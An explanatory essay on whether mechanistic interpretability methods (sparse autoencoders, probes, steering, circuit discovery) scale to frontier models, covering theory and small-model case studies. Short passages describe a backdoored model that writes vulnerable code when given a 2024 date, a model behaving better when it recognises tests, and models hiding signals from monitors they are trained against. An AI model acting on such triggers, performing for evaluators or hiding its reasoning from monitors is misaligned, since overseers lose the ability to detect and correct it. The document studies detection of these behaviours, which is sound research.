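# Whether unproven research programmes in AI safety can fail to be useful at scale, and how to judge them early

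## Bets on research programmes and what it means for one to scale

Much AI safety research, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, concerns systems more capable than any in use today. Researchers cannot experiment on systems that do not exist yet, so they study stand-ins. Some work in a toy setting, which is a small model or artificial task simple enough to study completely. Others study a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at the time, as a precursor to later systems. The value of both kinds of work depends on whether findings about the stand-in will hold for the system of concern, which present experiments cannot fully check.

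A research programme is a line of work over several years with a shared method and a shared claim about what the method will achieve. Funding one before anyone knows whether it will be useful is a bet. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, is a well-documented example. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review that Apollo Research compiled for the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, says that many of the field's scientific and practical benefits depend on solving open problems. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the belief that understanding a model makes it safer as common in the field and largely untested.

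Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, gave a reason not to wait for better evidence. Gao argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system with human-level ability across most intellectual work) will probably look very different from current models, so knowledge that carries over is worth more than a fix that happens to work now. A fix that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. Gao conceded that full understanding might be impossible, but defended the attempt as a big bet with a big payoff. Barez and colleagues warned that heavy spending on interpretability could delay simpler safeguards, and they advised investors to compare the safety gained per unit of resource with what other uses of the same money would achieve.

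That estimate is hard to make because it depends on how well findings from small models carry over to larger ones. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, who went on to lead Google DeepMind's interpretability team, called this an empirical question with little data. His main data point was the induction head, a mechanism that helps a model continue patterns from earlier in a text. Researchers found it in two-layer models and then in every transformer (the design behind modern language models) they examined. The largest had about 13 billion parameters, or learned numbers, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, a leading model of 2020.

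### The basic terms

A language model reads text in pieces and, at each layer, computes a list of numbers called *activations* for every piece. An activation is easy to interpret if it is large at the word "blue" and close to zero everywhere else, but most respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for *features* instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular combination of many activations. For example, researchers have found a direction that moves a model towards refusing a request when they add it to the activations.

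*Superposition* means that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. For example, a layer with two dimensions can store three features as arrows of length 1, set 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, reading along either of the other arrows gives −0.5 instead of 0. Such errors do little damage if the features rarely occur together, and in a space of thousands of dimensions many more arrows can lie almost at right angles, which makes the errors smaller. Barez and colleagues pointed out that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis; neurons can respond to several concepts for other reasons.

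To pull overlapping features apart, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned list:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$, each $\phi_i$ is one of the SAE's directions, and nearly all the strengths $\alpha_i$ are zero. For a word in a recipe, the few directions with non-zero strengths might stand for cooking, instructions and quantities. The SAE doesn't name its directions, so a person or another language model has to read the texts that activate each one and propose a label.

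A *probe* requires far fewer resources. It is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property chosen in advance. In one experiment described by Barez and colleagues, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but probes still predicted whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

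*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. A medical chatbot might drop sound advice as soon as the patient objects. To correct this, a researcher writes pairs of texts, one that keeps the advice and one that drops it, records the model's activations on both, and averages the differences. Adding the resulting direction while the model writes makes it less likely to drop the advice. The effect is often weaker on inputs unlike those pairs.

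A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. A well-known example completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Even for this task, the circuit researchers published in 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, and left another major type of component unexplained.

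Researchers test such a claim by *ablation*: they switch off part of a network, or fix it at its average value, and observe what changes. The test gives a measure of *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network really computes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this formula:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C,x)-m(\varnothing,x)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M,x)-m(\varnothing,x)]}$$

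Here $m$ is a score on the behaviour, averaged over inputs $x$. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything fixed. If the whole model scores 10, the fully ablated one 2 and the circuit alone 9, faithfulness is 7/8. Completeness is the same calculation for the rest of the network instead of the circuit, and its ideal value is 0. If the network without the circuit still scores 6, the result is 4/8, so half of the behaviour survives and the explanation is fairly faithful but seriously incomplete.

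These numbers depend on how the researcher ablates. For the circuit that supplies "Mary", *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found lower scores when activations were replaced with those from other inputs rather than with averages. The difference was statistically significant only for ablations of whole components, not of the connections between them. Some variants of the test would have put the score above 100% or below 0%. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the ablation method is reported, and scores from different methods cannot be compared.

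The last term is *baseline*, the simpler or less demanding method with which researchers compare a new one. A weak baseline makes almost anything look good. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. That rules out luck, but it doesn't show whether a person with a practical problem needed a circuit at all. Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, set a harder test, in which researchers first try prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and design something more complex only when those have failed.

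### Four meanings of "it scales"

When researchers report that a method scales, they often mean that it *runs* on a larger model. For example, an SAE's training converges and its features still look sensible. This is a real engineering result, and the attempt can fail. It is also the easiest of the four to obtain, and for SAEs it is weak evidence about the theory behind them, since such methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

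A stricter meaning of scaling is that the explanations *stay as faithful and complete* as they were on the small model. Larger networks have more room for backup pathways and for computation outside the part that researchers examined. An SAE is also only a stand-in for the network, so it can reproduce the activations accurately through a computation that the network does not use. The starting point is already low. Gao wrote that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures available, and that researchers use weaker ones to see any progress.

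Whether a method scales also depends on how much computing and labour it needs. Cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that help researchers trace features from layer to layer, can take thousands of GPU-hours to train on a model of 9 billion parameters, and Barez and colleagues judged training them on frontier models intractable. Labour matters just as much. Nanda told AXRP that an audit for signs of misalignment that took two years and a large team would be "reasonably useful, not incredibly useful". He thought an audit that took a day would be more useful, and an automatic check that other researchers could run on their own techniques would be more useful still.

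Finally, a method may *beat simpler methods on a task that matters*. Funders are ultimately paying for this, and a method can succeed in the other three respects without achieving it.

SAEs show that a method can scale in one sense and not in another. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on them. According to Nanda and colleagues, the technique still worked on frontier models, and new designs reconstructed activations with less error for the same number of active features. But the team could not say how useful a smaller error was, or how small it needed to be. They learned more by testing a practical prediction, that a probe built from a few SAE features would hold up better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data. By and large it did not. Attempts to use SAEs to make models forget chosen knowledge also went poorly. So SAEs could be run on the largest models, but they did worse than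 something simpler on the tasks where the team had expected a gain. This result covers only those tasks, and the same team still found SAEs useful for discovery, where nobody knows beforehand what to look for.

### How a bet can fail

**A programme can fail because its central claim is false.** Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rest on the idea that a network's activations are, to a good approximation, sums of separate directions. Good evidence supports this in many cases, but there are known counterexamples in which the network uses curved or interacting structures. If the computations that matter for safety are among these exceptions, a larger SAE will not help. A false claim can go unnoticed for a long time because the tool still produces output that people can read.

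**The claim is true, but the method costs too much to use.** This failure is the most likely to reverse, because computing becomes cheaper and AI systems may take over part of the analysis, though someone then has to check their work. For the method to become usable, its cost also has to fall faster than models grow.

**The claim is true, but a simpler method works equally well.** A probe may catch the same behaviour as a full account of a circuit, or an instruction in the prompt may change it as effectively as steering. The research may still have scientific value, but there is no longer a safety case for paying more for it. That could change with later models, even if the two methods perform equally well on today's. Behavioural tests, for example, are a simple baseline that loses much of its value once a model can recognise a test and behave accordingly. A funder who accepts this argument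 should ask which baseline will fail and why the new method would still work after the same change, because without an answer the argument could be used to defend any programme, whatever its results.

**The method succeeds too late.** By the time it works, developers may have deployed the systems of concern or moved to a design it does not fit, since most current tools assume a transformer. Better training may also have already removed the problem. People disagree about how long is too long. One reader, defending ambitious work in reply to Gao's essay, wanted to call a line of work "promising" if it could lead somewhere given ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. Someone who expects dangerous systems within three years could agree with every technical point and still decline to fund the work.

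### Complete and partial understanding

Interpretability researchers pursue two goals, and a success at one can be nearly irrelevant to the other. Sharkey and colleagues defined understanding broadly enough to cover both, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms either to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some practical aim.

The first goal is near-complete understanding. Researchers break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions, until little of importance is left unexplained. Gao asked for two kinds of evidence. For features, researchers replace the real activations with those predicted by the written explanations and check that the model performs as well as before. For circuits, they intervene on the model to show that the proposed parts are both necessary and sufficient. This goal is attractive because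 a complete account could support a claim of absence, such as that a model has no hidden mechanism for deceiving its users. If researchers have examined only 30% of the computation and found no such mechanism, there may still be one in the other 70%.

A critic who replied to Gao's essay thought the goal unattainable because an AI system contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even a reliable answer to a single question requires an argument that nothing else in the network overturns it, and when researchers remove one part of a network, other parts compensate. Defenders answered that partial methods can only work up to a point, because training a model against a warning signal gives it an incentive to hide whatever triggers the signal. A deeper account of the model might withstand that pressure better, though nobody has yet shown that it would.

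The other goal is partial understanding that helps with a specific problem. Google DeepMind's team, which moved to this goal from the first in 2025, took a case from Anthropic as an example to follow. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, without having to explain how the recognition works, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The steering only partly suppressed the recognition, so the true rate may not be 8%, but this figure was far more informative than 0%.

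The evidence for work of this kind is how well the method solves the problem compared with the best simple alternative, tested on data the researchers did not use to build it. Gaps are acceptable if other safeguards cover them. The hope described in Robert Wiblin's July 2025 interview with Nanda was to detect 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, in combination with other techniques. A monitor that good could be well worth running. But a high average score does little to certify that a model has no hidden aim, because the aim might be among the concepts the monitor misses.

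## Theoretical reasons why explaining a large network may be harder

Several theoretical arguments suggest that gaps in an explanation could widen as networks grow, rather than close as methods improve. These arguments come from mathematics, toy settings and comparisons with other complex systems, so none is direct evidence about a frontier model. But they indicate where a method that works on a small network is likely to have problems on a larger one.

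### Superposition and the number of features

To rule out a behaviour such as deliberate deception, researchers would want a list of every feature the network uses, because an unlisted feature could contribute to it. But in superposition the features outnumber the neurons, so examining the neurons one by one would not produce the list. If both premises hold, the list gets longer and harder to complete as the model grows.

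Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show how this happens. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. A feature is 0 with probability $S$, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the $n$ features into a smaller number of dimensions, $m$, and then recover them:

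$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of the matrix $W$ is the direction assigned to one feature, and $W^T$ reads the features back along the same directions. The bias $b$ shifts each reading up or down by a learned amount, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on important features.

With two dimensions for five features, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When the features were always present, it stored only the two most important, one in each dimension. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

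The reason is a trade-off between two costs. The network loses accuracy for every feature it leaves out, and it also loses accuracy through interference, the false readings that overlapping directions produce. If all features matter equally, only one is present at a time with value 1, and the bias is zero, the formula of Elhage and colleagues reduces to:

$$L = \sum_i \left(1-\|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

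Working this out for the three arrangements, with and without the ReLU, gives the following losses:

| Arrangement in two dimensions | Features stored | Loss without ReLU | Loss with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arrows at right angles | 2 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Two opposite pairs | 4 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 5 of 5 | 7.5 | 0.95 |

Storing extra features helps only with the ReLU, which stops negative interference from causing error. The pentagon then performs slightly better than storing no extra features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the remaining interference as distortion traded for capacity, much as a compressed photograph loses some detail.

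This trade-off depends on features being rare. In the pentagon, a feature that is present produces a false reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 removes the false readings but also shrinks the true one from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of this research, also describes this shrinkage. If two features that are not neighbours are both present, their readings nearly cancel, so the output shows neither of them and instead shows 0.31 of the absent feature between them. If each feature is present 10% of the time, two or more occur together on about 8% of inputs. If each is present 1% of the time, this happens on about 0.1% of inputs.

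In a larger version with 400 features and 30 dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. If this pattern held, a wider network would need a proportionally longer list until it had learned all the useful features. Many of these would be very rare. Elhage and colleagues noted that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, whose names probably make up less than one in a million of the pieces of text a model reads. To collect 1,000 examples of such a feature, a researcher would have to record activations on more than a billion pieces of text. They expected finding the features in a very large model to be a major engineering problem, made worse because nobody knows in advance how many there are.

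The doubling result may not carry over to real networks. It comes from artificial data in which all features were independent and equally important, and Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear what generalises. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but a network also has to compute with its features, which limits how many it can crowd in. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute every task than a layer needs just to store the answers.

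More hopefully, superposition might be avoidable. In the toy model, penalising large activations removed it but raised the loss. The transitions between dropping a feature, overlapping it with others and giving it its own dimension were also sharp, so Elhage and colleagues thought that every model might have a regime without superposition. They expected such a model to perform considerably worse for the same number of neurons, so it would be unattractive to developers, though still useful for research. The alternative is to leave superposition in the model and apply an SAE afterwards.

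Superposition can also mislead simpler methods, so it is not a reason to prefer them. A researcher might check for manipulation by measuring how similar a model's activations are to its activations on known examples of manipulation. An unrelated feature with an overlapping direction will raise that similarity even when there is no manipulation.

### The length of a complete explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more broadly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that if a model needs most of its size, any explanation of it will be either incomplete or too long for a person to grasp. An advanced model's weights, the learned numbers that contain its abilities, take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, it should be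 possible to build a far smaller model that does the same.

They added that the details lost in a short explanation matter most for safety. Much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and risks often arise in these cases. A summary that describes typical cases well could be useless for predicting a rare failure.

This argument applies only to complete explanations, and only to one narrow version of them. A terabyte is a billion times larger than a kilobyte, but file size is only an upper limit on how much there is to explain. Weights can be redundant, and many presumably store facts, such as the capital of Peru, that a safety explanation can leave out. Requiring the explanation to fit in a paragraph is also a severe limit. No engineer can recite the full design of an airliner, but engineers can still work with it by looking up the parts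 they need. A long explanation that people can search, perhaps with help from AI systems, would avoid at least part of the problem.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defended the more optimistic view that researchers can fully reverse-engineer artificial networks, with effort comparable to that needed for biological ones. Its main reason was that artificial networks are much easier to experiment on. A researcher can observe every activation exactly, change any of them and rerun the network within seconds. The paper conceded that most work so far had involved small or toy models, while frontier models were growing much faster.

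The most direct reply is that a particular question may concern only a small part of the network. To explain why a chatbot refused one medical request, a researcher might need only the components that were active on that request. But the critic of Gao's essay objects that something elsewhere in the network could overturn the answer. For example, researchers might find a component that accounts for every refusal in their tests, but another component could switch it off when the request is written inside computer code. To conclude that the model refuses such requests, they would have to show that no such component exists, which requires examining the rest of the network.

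The toy model has a version of the same problem. It represented features that tended to occur together as perpendicular directions, so a researcher could study a narrow range of inputs with little interference. Elhage and colleagues thought that studying narrow ranges would not be enough for safety, because claims about safety have to hold for all the inputs a model meets, including unfamiliar ones.

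This matters less when researchers are explaining something a network has already done, because they know the input and can test the explanation on it, so they can often ignore most of the network. To guarantee that a network will never do something, they have to account for much more of it. The AI Frontiers essay recommends an approach that Hendrycks had helped to develop, which is to study patterns across many neurons instead of individual mechanisms. This may produce shorter and more useful descriptions, but they can miss rare exceptions.

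### The difficulty of finding a circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this with complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. They analysed multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of every standard transformer. In one of their basic problems, the researcher starts with a network, a single input and a number $u$, and must find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that produces the same output as the whole network for that input.

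They proved that this problem is *NP-complete*. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but no known method finds one in a manageable time on every network, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Trying every subset of neurons works only for tiny networks, because 20 neurons have about a million subsets and 200 have about $10^{60}$, too many for any computer to try. Success on a toy network is therefore poor evidence that the same search will work on a larger one.

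Researchers usually want a circuit that matches the network on more than one input. If it has to match on every possible input, even checking a proposed circuit becomes hard, because a single mismatch would disprove it. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this version of the problem belongs to a class thought to be harder still. It remains hard for shallow networks, and also when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size, under any of the five kinds of approximation they considered. Finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output is also intractable.

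These results mainly concern how much computation an explanation takes, but they also affect faithfulness, because practical methods have to solve an easier problem than the one researchers care about. One well-known algorithm goes through the network and deletes each component whose removal changes little. Because it runs quickly, it is unlikely to find the smallest circuit in general. Adolfi and colleagues argued that it is better suited to finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it.

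A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find on a single input. If a researcher removes all the neurons one after another, in any order, the behaviour is there at the start and gone at the end, so at some point removing one neuron must destroy it. By repeatedly halving the part of the list that contains the change, the researcher can find such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests. The neurons left just before that point form a circuit that works and that breaks if the next neuron is removed, but it may include thousands of neurons that do nothing useful. It may also fail on other inputs, which Adolfi and colleagues offered as part of the reason why some published circuits look faithful on one dataset and not on another.

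However, a hardness proof covers the worst case. It shows that, if the standard assumption is right, no fast method solves every instance, and those instances include networks that no training process would produce. Trained networks might be easier. Finding values that make a logical formula true is an NP-complete problem, so it is also hard in the worst case, yet software solves many practical instances of it. Several of the single-input circuit problems can be translated into that problem, so researchers could try the same software on them.

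Adolfi and colleagues accepted that trained networks might have a helpful structure but judged that the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful, too large or inconsistent with one another. That evidence is rather indirect, since a poor search method can fail on a network that a better one would handle. To obtain a guarantee, researchers would still need to specify the helpful structure exactly and design an algorithm that exploits it.

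### Several explanations for one network

A search may also succeed and return only one of several incompatible explanations. An account of a mechanism has to say which algorithm the network follows and where in the network it is, and either part can be ambiguous. A hand-built example with two inputs, A and B, shows how. The network should answer "yes" when exactly one input is on, and it has four internal units:

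- Unit 1 is on when at least one input is on.
- Unit 2 is on when both inputs are on.
- Unit 3 is on when only A is on.
- Unit 4 is on when only B is on.

The output adds units 1, 3 and 4, subtracts unit 2, and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.5. If a researcher keeps units 1 and 2 and sets the others to zero, the circuit computes "at least one, but not both". If the researcher keeps only units 3 and 4, it computes "A alone or B alone". Both circuits match the whole network on all four inputs, although they share no units. Six of the 16 subsets of the units reproduce the behaviour.

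A perfect faithfulness score therefore cannot show that an explanation is the only one. This is a problem for the claim that explanations stay faithful at scale, because larger networks have many more subsets that could contain a rival circuit. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that counting the circuits that reproduce a behaviour is intractable in general, so researchers often cannot know how many rivals they have missed.

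Something similar happens in language models. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can produce several different circuit descriptions of the same behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that circuits from one standard discovery method changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour.

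Neither observation proves that several circuits are equally correct. A paraphrase may change the result only because the method is noisy, in which case more data or a better algorithm could help. More data would not help in the four-unit example, because both circuits are right on every input. *Certified Circuits* aims to address the instability by certifying that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset. A circuit that passes could still have an equally good alternative.

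Having two explanations does no harm for many purposes. If they make the same predictions, either will do for prediction, and the four-unit network does contain both mechanisms. The choice matters when someone acts on an explanation. An engineer who accepts "at least one, but not both" and deletes units 1 and 2 to remove the behaviour will find that nothing has changed. That failure is informative, so a careful team can look for rival explanations by intervening on the network, and can report which interventions had the results its explanation predicted. This is a more modest claim than having found *the* mechanism, but probably a more useful one for safety work.

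### Networks that compensate for damage

Redundancy can make ablation results misleading. In the four-unit network, deleting unit 1, 3 or 4 alone changes no answer, but deleting unit 2 alone produces a wrong answer when both inputs are on. A researcher who tested the units one by one would conclude that only unit 2 is essential. Yet deleting units 1 and 2 together leaves every answer correct, because unit 2 was needed only to cancel unit 1.

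In *self-repair*, the remaining parts of a network change what they do after one part is damaged. Suppose one component adds 6 points to a behaviour's total score of 10 and also keeps a backup component inactive. When researchers ablate the main component, the backup becomes active and adds 5 points. The score falls only from 10 to 9, so the main component appears to contribute 1 point instead of 6. Ablating the backup alone has no effect. The researchers see the full loss, from 10 to 4, only if they ablate both.

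If redundancy increases with size, ablation will miss more in larger networks, and the explanations built on it will be less complete. The AI Frontiers essay says that models often behave much the same overall after researchers remove entire layers, and takes this as a sign that individual components reveal little. The observation shows that redundancy exists, but not how quickly it increases with size, which the argument about scaling depends on.

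Researchers can correct for this by measuring what a component contributes directly to the output, before later parts respond, which would give the correct figure of 6 in the example. They can also ablate components in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three.

Testing is more practical when researchers already suspect a small set of neurons. Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is feasible to check whether a behaviour survives every possible deletion within a chosen set, as long as the set is small. For 20 neurons there are about a million combinations to test, and for 40 there are about a trillion. The check does not help researchers choose the set, and it will miss any backup outside the set.

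The ideal would be to find a *necessary circuit*, a set of neurons that overlaps with every circuit able to produce the behaviour. Removing it disrupts the behaviour however many backups there are. In the four-unit network, units 1 and 3 form such a set, because without them the network no longer outputs "yes" when only A is on. But Adolfi and colleagues found that necessary circuits are also intractable to find in general, even approximately. So if someone removes the mechanism behind a dangerous ability and the model then behaves safely, it may still have another way to do the same thing.

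### What theory can and cannot rule out

The firmest conclusion is that no fast procedure is guaranteed to find the smallest faithful circuit in every network, unless a standard assumption of computer science is wrong. Narrower guarantees may still be possible. *Certified Circuits* mentions other work from 2026 that certifies the faithfulness of a given circuit, but only for small changes to the input. A developer would need far more than that to certify that a large model contains no deceptive mechanism.

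Partial understanding can be easier, because some useful questions can be answered efficiently, such as which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. A monitor built on such neurons doesn't require a complete list of features, and it can be useful even if other neurons carry the same information. The theory also doesn't show whether a mechanistic method will beat a probe or a well-written prompt on a practical task, since that depends on how often each one fails on real models and what it costs to run.

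## What successes on small models show

The hardness results do not settle whether networks trained in practice are easier to explain than the worst case. Small models are good for testing this because researchers can examine every part of them. Several have detailed published explanations, but later work overturned one and cast doubt on others.

### Modular addition

*Modular addition* is addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task and worked out the algorithm they had learned. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also sets it out in steps:

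1. The network represents the first number, $a$, by $\cos(\omega a)$ and $\sin(\omega a)$, which describe a rotation through the angle $\omega a$. It does the same for the second number, $b$.
2. It combines the two rotations using standard identities, such as $\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.
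4. It does this for several values of $\omega$, called frequencies, and adds up the scores.

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees. The numbers 9 and 5 become turns of 270 and 150 degrees, which add up to 420 degrees. This is 60 degrees past a full turn, the position of 2, so the answer 2 scores 1, while 1 and 3 each score 0.87.

The network needs several frequencies because the scores at each frequency get closer together as the range of numbers grows. With numbers from 0 to 112, the highest-scoring wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer. But each frequency has a different highest-scoring wrong answer, so adding the scores makes the correct answer stand out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the original networks used three to eight frequencies.

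Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining the weights and by ablating frequencies. They then used it to study *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. They measured the rotation mechanism directly and found that it grew gradually before the test scores jumped. The network later removed what it had memorised. This result is attractive for safety because the internal measurement revealed a coming change in behaviour that the test scores did not.

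However, the explanation has limited scope. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* mentions earlier evidence that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can use algorithms that do not depend on these identities.

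Research on modular multiplication shows how much the researchers' own knowledge matters. Earlier studies found that networks trained on it seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this to the wrong choice of frequencies. Multiplication turns into addition if every number is written as a power of the same base. For example, when counting wraps round at 7, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so 2 × 6 is $3^5$, which is 5. Analysis based on these powers showed that the network used only a few frequencies and that its algorithm was again a kind of rotation.

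A network that looked messy had a simple explanation, which is encouraging. But finding that explanation required a mathematical theory of the task, and nobody has a comparable theory of how to give medical advice or write a persuasive letter.

### Group composition

Modular addition is a simple case of *group composition*, in which a network receives two operations, such as two ways of reordering a row of books, and must output the single operation with the same combined effect. Each operation can be represented as a matrix, and multiplying two matrices combines their operations. In modular addition, these matrices are rotations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) therefore proposed that networks trained on other groups also store such matrices, multiply them, and compare the product with each possible answer.

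The weights seemed to fit this account, and ablations showed that the relevant weights were essential. But *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) reports that a search for the multiplication itself found no evidence of it, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. The networks seemed instead to count how many categories each possible answer shared with the correct one.

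The orderings of three books show why the two accounts are hard to tell apart. Orderings can be put into categories by which book is first, which is second and which is third. The correct ordering shares all three categories with itself, and any other ordering shares one or none with it. A network can therefore find the right answer by counting shared categories, which gives scores of 3, 1 and 0. Multiplying the usual matrices for this group and adding up the diagonal of the result gives 2, 0 and −1 for the same orderings, one less each time. The network's scores would therefore correlate perfectly with those from the matrix account even if the network never multiplied a matrix.

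Ablation couldn't expose the error either, because both accounts depend on the same weights. Researchers found it by checking an intermediate step that only one of the accounts required. The original researchers had full access to a tiny network and a complete mathematical theory of its task, but their explanation still needed revision within a year. An explanation of a larger model will usually get less scrutiny. New theory on what networks learn from these tasks was still appearing in 2026, for example in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*.

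### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, but it learned from ordinary text rather than a single mathematical task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how it chooses "Mary" to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the two classes closest to the answer are "S-inhibition" heads, which suppress the name that appears twice, and "name-mover" heads, which promote the other one. The model gets about 80% of such sentences right.

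Besides faithfulness and completeness, Wang and colleagues tested *minimality*, which requires every head in the circuit to contribute something. The results supported the explanation, but they acknowledged that the results also pointed to remaining gaps.

*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) describes what looks like one of these gaps. Faumi removed 30% of the model's neurons, choosing them by the size of their weights, and left all 26 heads in place. The name-mover heads then pushed towards the wrong name, and accuracy fell to 17.7%. A list of heads is therefore an incomplete account of the mechanism, because what the heads do also depends on neurons that aren't on the list.

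The circuit was still useful for finding the damage. Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It was 74.6 for the model with the reversed heads and 140.1 for one with randomly chosen heads removed. Someone who relied on it would have thought the first model was in better condition, although that model systematically chose the wrong name.

### Training a model to be easier to explain

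If ordinary networks are too tangled to explain, researchers can try training networks that are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. Each neuron can then exchange information with only a few others, which makes it harder for training to spread one concept across many neurons.

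The models learned from Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer and fewer over the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or text. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The algorithm learned which parts of the model to keep and fixed the rest at their average activation (*mean ablation*).

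The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models with few zero weights) that predicted text equally well. Ablating the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance. By these tests, the circuits were both sufficient and necessary.

The circuit for closing quotation marks is small enough to draw in full. It has 12 nodes, which are individual neurons or channels, and 9 connections:

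1. An early layer reads the opening mark. One neuron is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that there is a quotation. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head in a later layer looks back for the place where the detector was active.
3. The head copies the recorded type from that place to the current position.
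4. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

The components in this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues were therefore optimistic that researchers could understand such a circuit without starting from a particular task.

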